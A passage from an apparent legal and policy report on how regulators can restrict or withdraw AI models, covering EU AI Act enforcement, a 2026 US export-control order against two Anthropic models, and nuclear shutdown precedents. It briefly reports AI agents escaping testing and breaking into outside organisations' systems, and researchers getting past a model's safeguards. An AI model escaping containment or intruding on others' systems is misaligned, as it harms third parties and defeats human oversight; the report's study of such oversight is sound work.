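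Requests under Article 93 are backed by fines. Under Article 101, a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a requested measure faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaches of the act's substantive duties, inadequate answers to a request for information and refusals to give evaluators access. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

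A fine of 3 percent of OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue would be about $390 million, or 11 days' revenue. That is hundreds of times the maximum for a single violation in California, though a rich company could still afford it. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company disobeys, but it only grants the power to impose fines. A company that paid and kept its model on the market would remain in breach, and the Commission could presumably fine it again. The threat of fines is weaker against a developer with no assets or staff in the EU.

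### How a promise becomes a duty

The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests a measure. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make them binding by decision under Article 93 and close the matter.

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework not to offer a model to the public until its safeguards stop 95 percent of attempts to get help with biological weapons. The company can change that figure whenever it likes. If it makes the same promise in a structured dialogue and the Commission accepts it by decision, the company can't lower the figure on its own, even if a rival releases a model with no safeguards. This would remove a weakness of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, which is their dependence on what competitors do.

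The Commission can make a promise from a published framework binding only if the developer offers it as a commitment, which the developer will probably do only if it expects something worse otherwise. The penalty for breaking a binding commitment is also not entirely clear. The Commission's procedural rules allow it to reopen a closed case, but Article 101 does not list a broken commitment as a separate ground for a fine. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to argue that breaking the commitment amounted to ignoring an Article 93 measure, or prove that the developer breached its underlying duties.

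EU competition law explicitly penalises companies that break binding commitments. In 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for breaking a commitment to offer Windows users a choice of web browsers. The Commission has also used commitments to remove a product feature under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In April 2024 it threatened to suspend a TikTok programme that rewarded users for watching videos, citing the risk of addiction. TikTok suspended the programme in the EU two days later and committed to withdraw it permanently, and the Commission made that commitment binding in August.

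### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, just before enforcement began. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in recruitment, but left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models on schedule. It also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems built on a model from the same provider, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The AI Office can therefore deal with both ChatGPT and the model that runs it.

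The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 providers. On 11 September, after a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He did not threaten to recall any particular model.

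After their agents broke into outside organisations' systems, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests so far and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

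Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models when the agents got out. But Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use, and the word "development" would have very little effect if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's argument is stronger for a model already on sale, because the developer's duties plainly apply to it, than for one that exists only in the laboratory.

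Even if the Commission won on this point, it might not get a useful suspension. The third kind of measure in Article 93 concerns a model's availability on the market. A company could withdraw a model from European customers and keep testing it in California, where its agents could still reach European computers over the internet. Better containment would address that danger more directly, and the Commission could require it as a measure to reduce risk or accept it as a binding commitment.

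### From first suspicion to withdrawal

Suppose a company sells a model in the EU, and members of the scientific panel discover a reliable way around the model's safeguards that lets a novice get detailed help making a known biological weapon. The panel sends the AI Office a formal alert, and the Commission asks the company for its test results and records of blocked requests. The company replies that its own testers couldn't reproduce the problem.

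The AI Office consults the member states' board and orders access to the model without its usual filters. The company may object to the experts the Commission chooses, but only on grounds such as a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise. The experts confirm the weakness. In the structured dialogue, the company offers to block the relevant biology questions until it has a better filter. If the experts find that the block works, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case with the model still on sale.

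If the block fails, the Commission can request a withdrawal. Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product safety checks. The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

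The developer can challenge the withdrawal order in the EU's General Court within two months. The case could take years, and the order applies in the meantime unless a judge suspends it. To get the order suspended, the developer must show that it has a plausible case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. EU judges rarely accept lost revenue as irreparable, because money can make up for it later. The developer will therefore usually be unable to keep its model available during the lawsuit.

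If the company ignores the request, the Commission can begin proceedings to fine it. The Commission sends the company its preliminary findings, gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing and lets it see the evidence on file. The company can ask the Court of Justice to review any fine, and the court may cancel, reduce or increase it.

Most of these steps have no fixed deadline, so the ordinary route could easily take months. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published by Lawfare, describes the Digital Services Act as the closest precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X (formerly Twitter) within months of that law taking effect for the largest platforms, but did not fine it until December 2025, two years later.

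The Commission can act faster under the procedural rules. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only preliminary evidence of a breach. In the biological weapons case, this could reduce the wait from months to days.

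Interim measures are the Commission's fastest power but, until a court rules on them, also the most open to challenge. A developer would have a serious argument against an order imposing them. The Digital Services Act itself gives the Commission power to impose interim measures, but the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models do not mention them. For these models, they appear only in rules that the Commission adopted under its authority to settle procedural details. A court could decide that a power to keep products off the market is too important to create that way.

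### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

A European regulator has already forced an AI developer to suspend a service. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing Italian users' personal data. It had found no legal basis for collecting people's data on a large scale to train the model, and no system for checking users' ages. A bug had also exposed some subscribers' payment details ten days earlier. ChatGPT can't answer users without processing what they type, so the order in effect banned the service in Italy. OpenAI blocked access from Italy the next day.

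In April the Garante set conditions for lifting the order, which included explaining how OpenAI used people's data, letting them object to that use and asking users to confirm their age. OpenAI met enough of them to restore ChatGPT on 28 April. The Garante had acted before any full investigation, but OpenAI knew what it had to fix, unlike Anthropic in June 2026.

The Garante's second order was less effective. In January 2025 it asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what data its chatbot collected and where it stored them. Unlike OpenAI, the companies behind the chatbot did not accept the Garante's authority, replying that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, but people who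 had installed it could reportedly still use it.

Regulators outside Europe have also blocked chatbots. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked xAI's Grok in January 2026 after people used it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. These cases show that governments will act quickly against a popular AI service when the harm is visible and the law is familiar. They are weaker evidence of what the Commission would do about a biological risk that had not yet hurt anyone. Regulators also could not use data protection law to restrict a dangerous model whose developer handled personal data properly.

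### Does a regional ban stop a model?

The Commission can order a model off the EU market but not off American or Asian markets. A developer can usually comply by refusing customers with European addresses or payment details. By contrast, the US order of June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide. Cornelißen points out that a European restriction might only make certain versions or features unavailable in the EU.

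Even within the banned territory, some people will get around the block. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italy's ChatGPT ban and found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools for evading internet blocks. A terrorist planning an attack would have a much stronger reason than a programmer to use such a tool, and could also use the model from another country. A regional ban therefore offers Europeans little direct protection against the catastrophic risks in safety frameworks.

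A ban puts more pressure on the developer than on its users. The EU has about 450 million people, and a developer that loses access to them has good reason to fix the model. If maintaining one version is cheaper than maintaining two, customers everywhere may get the improved safeguards. This is more likely when the problem is a flaw that is cheap to fix than when it is a capability that customers elsewhere want. To keep such a capability, the company may leave the EU version restricted and sell the full model in the rest of the world. Meta similarly withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, citing uncertain regulation.

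The pressure also depends on whether the Commission is willing to accept the consequences of a ban. European businesses that had built products on the model would have to switch to another one, while their American competitors could keep using it. Banning a leading US model would probably also provoke the US government, which has repeatedly objected to European regulation of American technology companies. These consequences make a binding commitment or a limit on particular features more likely than a full recall, unless the Commission has clear evidence of grave danger.

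## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took two Anthropic models offline in one evening by sending the company a letter. The European Commission would usually need months to take a model off the market. Commerce used export-control law, which restricts what Americans may send or disclose to foreigners. It acted on a judgement about national security and did not find that Anthropic had broken its safety framework. Commerce lifted the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether the order was lawful.

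### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for everyone else and had safeguards to stop users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

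Two days later Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told administration officials that its researchers had got Fable 5 to do some cybersecurity work that the safeguards should have blocked. At least five other companies called officials. On Friday 12 June the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, an official told Axios. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Both models were still available when the letter arrived late that afternoon, but users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

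Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement would last until further notice. He also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not order Anthropic to shut either model down, and Americans could lawfully have kept using both.

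Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners living in the United States, whom the order also covered. Nor would checking account holders' passports have been enough, since other people could use the models through those accounts. If an American bank had built Fable 5 into a tool that its staff used around the world, a request from one Canadian employee could have put Anthropic in breach. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that the restriction could extend to any internal tool or automated agent that passed requests to the models. Anthropic had a few hours to act and faced the threat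 of prosecution, so its only safe course was to shut the models down completely. The shutdown also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### Two accounts of the dispute

David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export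 controls on Anthropic*.

Anthropic mainly disputes how serious the problem was. The company tested other models and found that weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Even its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and saw the report through Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

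The government has not published technical evidence to the contrary. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did such assessments. Anthropic says researchers from that centre later tested the original safeguards and a strengthened version and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has the stronger case on the narrow question of what Amazon had found, although most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic.

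Officials could still have had good reason to worry. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release. Officials who learned of one gap in those safeguards might reasonably have feared others. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that Anthropic's defence works only if the government cares about what a model adds to the tools attackers already have. If the government restricts any model with a dangerous capability, it makes no difference that other models have the same one. Commerce has not published a standard that shows which approach it took.

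Officials may have had a second concern. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the government thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern with the company, according to Hoefer. If the report is right, the concern would fit the legal grounds for the order better than the gap in Fable 5's safeguards does.

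The government's motives are also in dispute. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the export order was connected to this dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. In August, a federal judge called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Her ruling did not concern the export order and does not show that Lutnick acted out of hostility. But given this history, the government needed to publish its evidence if it wanted people to trust its judgement.

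### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

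In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes these terms from a letter seen by Reuters. Lutnick wrote that Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

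Anthropic also trained a new classifier, an automated system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and those then go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to give the government access to future models before release if they significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test the models and their safeguards. It also promised to tell the government promptly about serious ways around its safeguards and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

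The terms Reuters described are vaguer than most safety frameworks but carry a much stronger sanction. It is unclear, for example, whether Anthropic would be failing to cooperate if it gave officials five days with its next model when they wanted thirty. Lutnick would decide, and if he found that it had failed to cooperate, he could restrict the models again. Nobody outside Anthropic has that power over the promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

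Other developers can learn little from the settlement about how to end such an order. On 18 June, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the requirement and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). When Lutnick lifted it, he cited his department's evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

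### How a letter can restrict a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Usually the bureau publishes a rule describing the items it controls, and exporters work out for themselves whether they need a licence.

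An "is informed" letter is faster. The bureau privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions, and the requirement applies at once, without public consultation. Kessler told the House committee that such a letter also doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Commerce has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and they tend to precede broader public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. NVIDIA received one in 2025.

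Lutnick's licence requirement stopped foreign access in practice until he changed his mind, although it was not formally a ban because the company could apply for permission. He required an "individually-validated license", which suits a shipment of chips to a named buyer but is unworkable for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of the 2018 act and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The second, section 744.22 of the regulations, lets the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

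The regulation allows a fast, private letter, but it applies to a short list of countries, and Lutnick's letter also covered Canadians and Britons. The statute is not limited to those countries, but the four House members pointed out that it calls for interagency consultation and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology to control. They asked whether Commerce had taken these steps and, if not, why it thought it could skip them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says there is no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds that covers every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

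Commerce used the deemed-export rule to cover foreigners inside the United States. The rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner there as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If a firm shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer in its Texas office, it needs the same licence as if it had sent the design to India. The rule does not apply to American citizens or lawful permanent residents.

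### Is using a model remotely an export?

Export law has traditionally dealt with things that move from one country to another. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on a server, and only the question and answer cross the border. Whether the Commerce Department could restrict this kind of use depends on what, if anything, the user has received.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the government's legal framework at least "facially plausible." The government's case is clearest for the model's weights, which are technology in the ordinary sense, but customers never receive them. A control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some of the researchers it needed to fix the problem.

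Rozenshtein also considered whether the model's answers could justify the order. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so if Fable 5 told a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, that answer might itself be a controlled export. This argument does not cover harmless answers, such as help with a spreadsheet. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block dangerous answers, which depends on the disputed facts about Amazon's report.

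He was more doubtful that access alone could count as an export. Export controls have not usually applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote use of controlled technology. The bill suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

Rozenshtein wrote before the text of the letter became public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which came out afterwards, is less favourable to the government. Lutnick imposed the requirement on the two models themselves, without mentioning particular answers or identifying any controlled items that the answers might help someone make. The theory about dangerous answers might have supported a different order, but it doesn't match the one Commerce issued.

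The essay also examines whether access counts as a "release", which the deemed-export rule requires. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities without seeing any of these. In distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers do this.

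The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code and convert it into object code for a computer to run. A determined engineer can reverse-engineer object code into something like the source, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make access to a program a release, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model one. The comparison is persuasive about what the current rules mean, but less so as a reason to leave them unchanged, because a competitor can profit from distillation without reconstructing the original model.

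Mayer Brown adds that the bureau issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have relied on to conclude that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter. An agency can change its view, but a court would normally expect it to explain why. Commerce gave no public explanation, so the critics have the stronger case about ordinary users. Commerce has a better case about foreign employees who handle the weights, but an order limited to them would have left Fable 5 online.

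It is unclear whether other laws would have served the government better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia, issued under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred the use of that act against "informational materials", which might well include a model's answers. According to the Harvard essay, this route is even weaker legally than export control.

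### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

On 23 June one of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the federal government in Washington, DC. Legion is a California company that makes software for lawyers, and its developers include Canadians working in Canada. It described the harm from losing Fable 5 as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to cancel the directive. It planned to seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing the directive while the case was pending.

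Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The act left Legion few other options because it exempts export controls from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually use to ask a judge to strike down an agency's decision as arbitrary. A plaintiff can still argue that the department acted outside the statute or violated the Constitution, but will find it much harder to win by showing that officials misjudged the evidence.

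Legion dropped the case once Anthropic's models were available abroad again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. Commerce could use the same argument about remote access again, and the next company to receive a letter would have no ruling from this case to rely on.

Anthropic did not sue. It was preparing an initial public offering and its best model was offline, so it had strong commercial reasons to settle. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) suggests that other companies may also find negotiation faster than litigation. That is probably good advice for a company, but it means the developer with the most at stake may never bring the case that would define the government's powers. Commerce also held no public hearing, whereas nuclear operators have a legal right to request one.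 Anthropic's only practical way to contest the order was to negotiate with the officials who had issued it.

### A sanction without a safety rule

Lutnick's grounds for the order had nothing to do with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so the company could have received the letter even if it had kept every promise in that policy. A developer could also break its framework without giving Commerce a reason to act. For example, a company might skip the biological tests it promised and release a model that helps an American extremist make a weapon. Safety frameworks exist to prevent this, but the case involves no foreign military intelligence service. Commerce might still restrict the model as an emerging technology, though that would stop the extremist only if the company could not tell him apart from a foreigner.

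The order was nevertheless a severe and binding sanction. Anyone who wilfully violates the Export Control Reform Act can go to prison for up to 20 years. A large developer can treat California's $1 million fine as a business expense, but its executives would have to serve any prison sentence themselves. Commerce also didn't have to wait for an accident or a court ruling that Anthropic had done something wrong.

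No independent party reviewed the decision. Commerce assessed the risk, imposed the requirement, negotiated the terms for lifting it and judged whether Anthropic had met them. Amodei had called that same month for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but based on outside assessment and with protection against political favouritism. Under export law, an administration could restrict a company it disliked while leaving a competitor with an equally capable model unrestricted, and it would not have to publish a threshold that would reveal the unequal treatment.

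### How far the precedent goes

The order has already given the government more influence over releases. On 2 June, ten days before the letter, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to share their most capable models with the government up to 30 days before release. The executive order expressly created no licensing requirement, but HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the process can be when a company that stays out might face export controls. Kessler also linked the process to export controls in July, when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

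At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not consider the process quite optimal. A person familiar with the Anthropic episode told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime". An administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government. Developers cannot look up this rough threshold, and a successor could drop it without telling anyone.

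The episode is much weaker as a legal precedent, because the only lawsuit over the order ended before a judge could rule on it. In July the Congressional Research Service listed oversight, new legislation and waiting for the courts as ways Congress could respond to the government's disputes with Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. Waiting may not settle the export control question if the Commerce Department lifts each order before a court can rule. The Remote Access Security Act would remove the most serious objection to restricting foreign users, but its power over remote exports would not extend to enforcing safety frameworks.

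Export controls also do not work against models whose weights are already public, because the regulations generally exempt published software. The US government cannot shut down by letter a model that a Chinese company runs on its own computers in China.

A future order might have less effect, even on a model hosted by an American company. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has updated its privacy policy so that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If developers can identify which users are American, they could comply with a similar letter by blocking foreigners and keep the model running for customers in the United States.

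## How a nuclear regulator forces a plant to shut down

Unlike the Commerce Department, which had to use an export law to restrict two AI models, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a power meant for shutting down reactors. A company may run a reactor only under an NRC licence, and the NRC can suspend that licence on safety grounds with immediate effect. It has hardly ever done so. By 2004 it had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where operators slept on duty. In 2001 its staff drafted a shutdown order for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio but accepted a later shutdown date instead, unaware that acid was eating through the lid of the reactor vessel.

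### The power to suspend a licence

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses both reactors and the people who operate them. It can shut down a plant that fails to meet the conditions of its licence and poses an undue risk to the public, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Some licence conditions require the owner to shut the plant down without an NRC order. For example, the Davis-Besse plant's licence required a shutdown if any coolant leaked through the walls of the pressurised system around the reactor core.

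The NRC issues shutdown orders under *§ 2.202 Orders* in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An order must state the violations the NRC alleges, or the "potentially hazardous conditions" or other facts that justify it, so the NRC doesn't have to show that the owner broke a rule. The owner has 20 days to answer under oath and can demand a hearing. Other people the order may harm can also request one.

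The order can take effect at once if the NRC finds that public health, safety or the public interest requires it, or that the violation was wilful. The NRC must give its reasons. The owner can then ask a presiding officer to lift the immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The owner must produce evidence for this, but the NRC's staff must persuade the officer that they had adequate evidence. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) clarified this burden of proof.

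The reactor stays off while the owner challenges the order. The presiding officer cannot pause the order while considering the challenge, and a ruling in the owner's favour has no effect until the commissioners act on it. The owner is no more able to keep operating during a dispute than Anthropic was in June 2026. Unlike Anthropic, though, the owner learns what the government thinks is wrong and gets a hearing.

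The regulation doesn't specify what an owner must do to restart a plant. Each order sets its own conditions, which can be as narrow as inspecting a set of pipes or as broad as reforming the company.

The NRC can also take milder action, such as sending a notice of violation or demanding that an owner explain why it should keep its licence. It can also issue a confirmatory action letter, which records steps the owner has agreed to take. These may include keeping the plant shut until the NRC approves a restart. The NRC doesn't have to prove its case, because the owner has consented. The letter is not an order, but owners keep these agreements largely because the NRC can issue an order if they don't.

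### Peach Bottom, 1987 to 1989

On 24 March 1987 the NRC's regional office received a report that operators at Peach Bottom had been sleeping in the control room. One week later the NRC ordered the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours and to keep Unit 2, which was already off for refuelling, shut down. The sleeping had gone on for at least five months, mostly on the night shift, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Stello (1988) told the commissioners in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* that some operators had also played video games on duty. An NRC official testified that the superintendent in charge of one shift had been asleep at the same time as three of its four operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*.

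No equipment had failed and nobody had been hurt, but the NRC acted because managers at every level of the plant knew, or should have known, what was happening and had not stopped it. It concluded that it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. The agency's executive director issued the order, according to the transcript of a 1987 NRC meeting.

The NRC could move this fast partly because it had already documented many problems at the plant. It fined the company three times in 1983 and 1984 for violations caused by staff errors. In June 1985, an NRC inspector saw an operator at the controls with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator claimed he was pretending to be asleep to fool the inspector. In June 1986, the NRC fined the company another $200,000 and reported a "complacent attitude" towards procedures, and its most senior staff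 official wrote to the company's chairman. Several of these details come from a briefing for Maryland's members of Congress, which the NRC released with a memo by one of its lawyers, Gutierrez (1987), *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*. The memo records a third-hand claim that an operator twice had to wake an NRC inspector.

To restart the plant, Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC to approve a detailed plan for running it safely. The company submitted one in August 1987. In October the NRC's staff paused its review because the plan did not address the company's failure to find and correct its own problems, and did not connect the causes it listed to the remedies. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the company then traced nine problems named in the order to four underlying causes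 and set out specific changes to deal with each.

The industry put pressure on the company too. In January 1988 Zack Pate, president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), sent a critical report to Philadelphia Electric's board and asked that the NRC receive a copy. INPO is an industry body whose ratings of plants affect their insurance. Pate called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", as quoted in TMIA's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*, a campaign group's history. Two months after the report, the company's chairman and its president both retired, and the head of its nuclear business moved to a construction project. The timing suggests that INPO's criticism mattered, but the company was also losing money every day that the reactors stood idle, so it is hard to say how much either pressure would have achieved alone.

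The company also replaced every operations manager at the plant and created a separate nuclear division. By March 1989 about half of its new managers had come from outside the company, and it promoted staff on performance instead of seniority, according to notes of a commissioner's visit filed with Stello's paper. In April the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the order, just over two years after the shutdown. The plant's return to full power would take several more months under NRC supervision, the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported.

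In August 1988 the NRC had proposed fining the company $1.25 million, more than it had ever fined anyone. It also fined 33 current and former operators between $500 and $1,000 each, the first time it had penalised individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. It decided against taking away the operators' licences because they had retrained and management bore much of the blame.

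The fines were far smaller than the cost of the shutdown, which the company put at $58 million for 1987. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) removed $5.85 million from the company's rates for the replacement electricity it had bought in April 1987. The company also promised not to charge customers for replacement power that it needed solely because of the order. At April's rate, the record fine would have paid for about six days of replacement power.

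Twenty years later, the NRC responded much more leniently when security guards were found sleeping at Peach Bottom. It issued a "white" finding, the second-lowest of its four grades of seriousness, and neither fined the company nor shut the reactors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* points out that in 1987 the operators had slept deliberately and management had tolerated it. The NRC had shut the plant because it no longer trusted the company, and loss of trust is harder to write into a rule than a number of sleeping staff.

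### Davis-Besse, 2001 to 2004

In early 2001 the owner of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of the metal tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. A tube with such a crack could break off and let out the water that cools the core. In August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by 31 December, or explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002.

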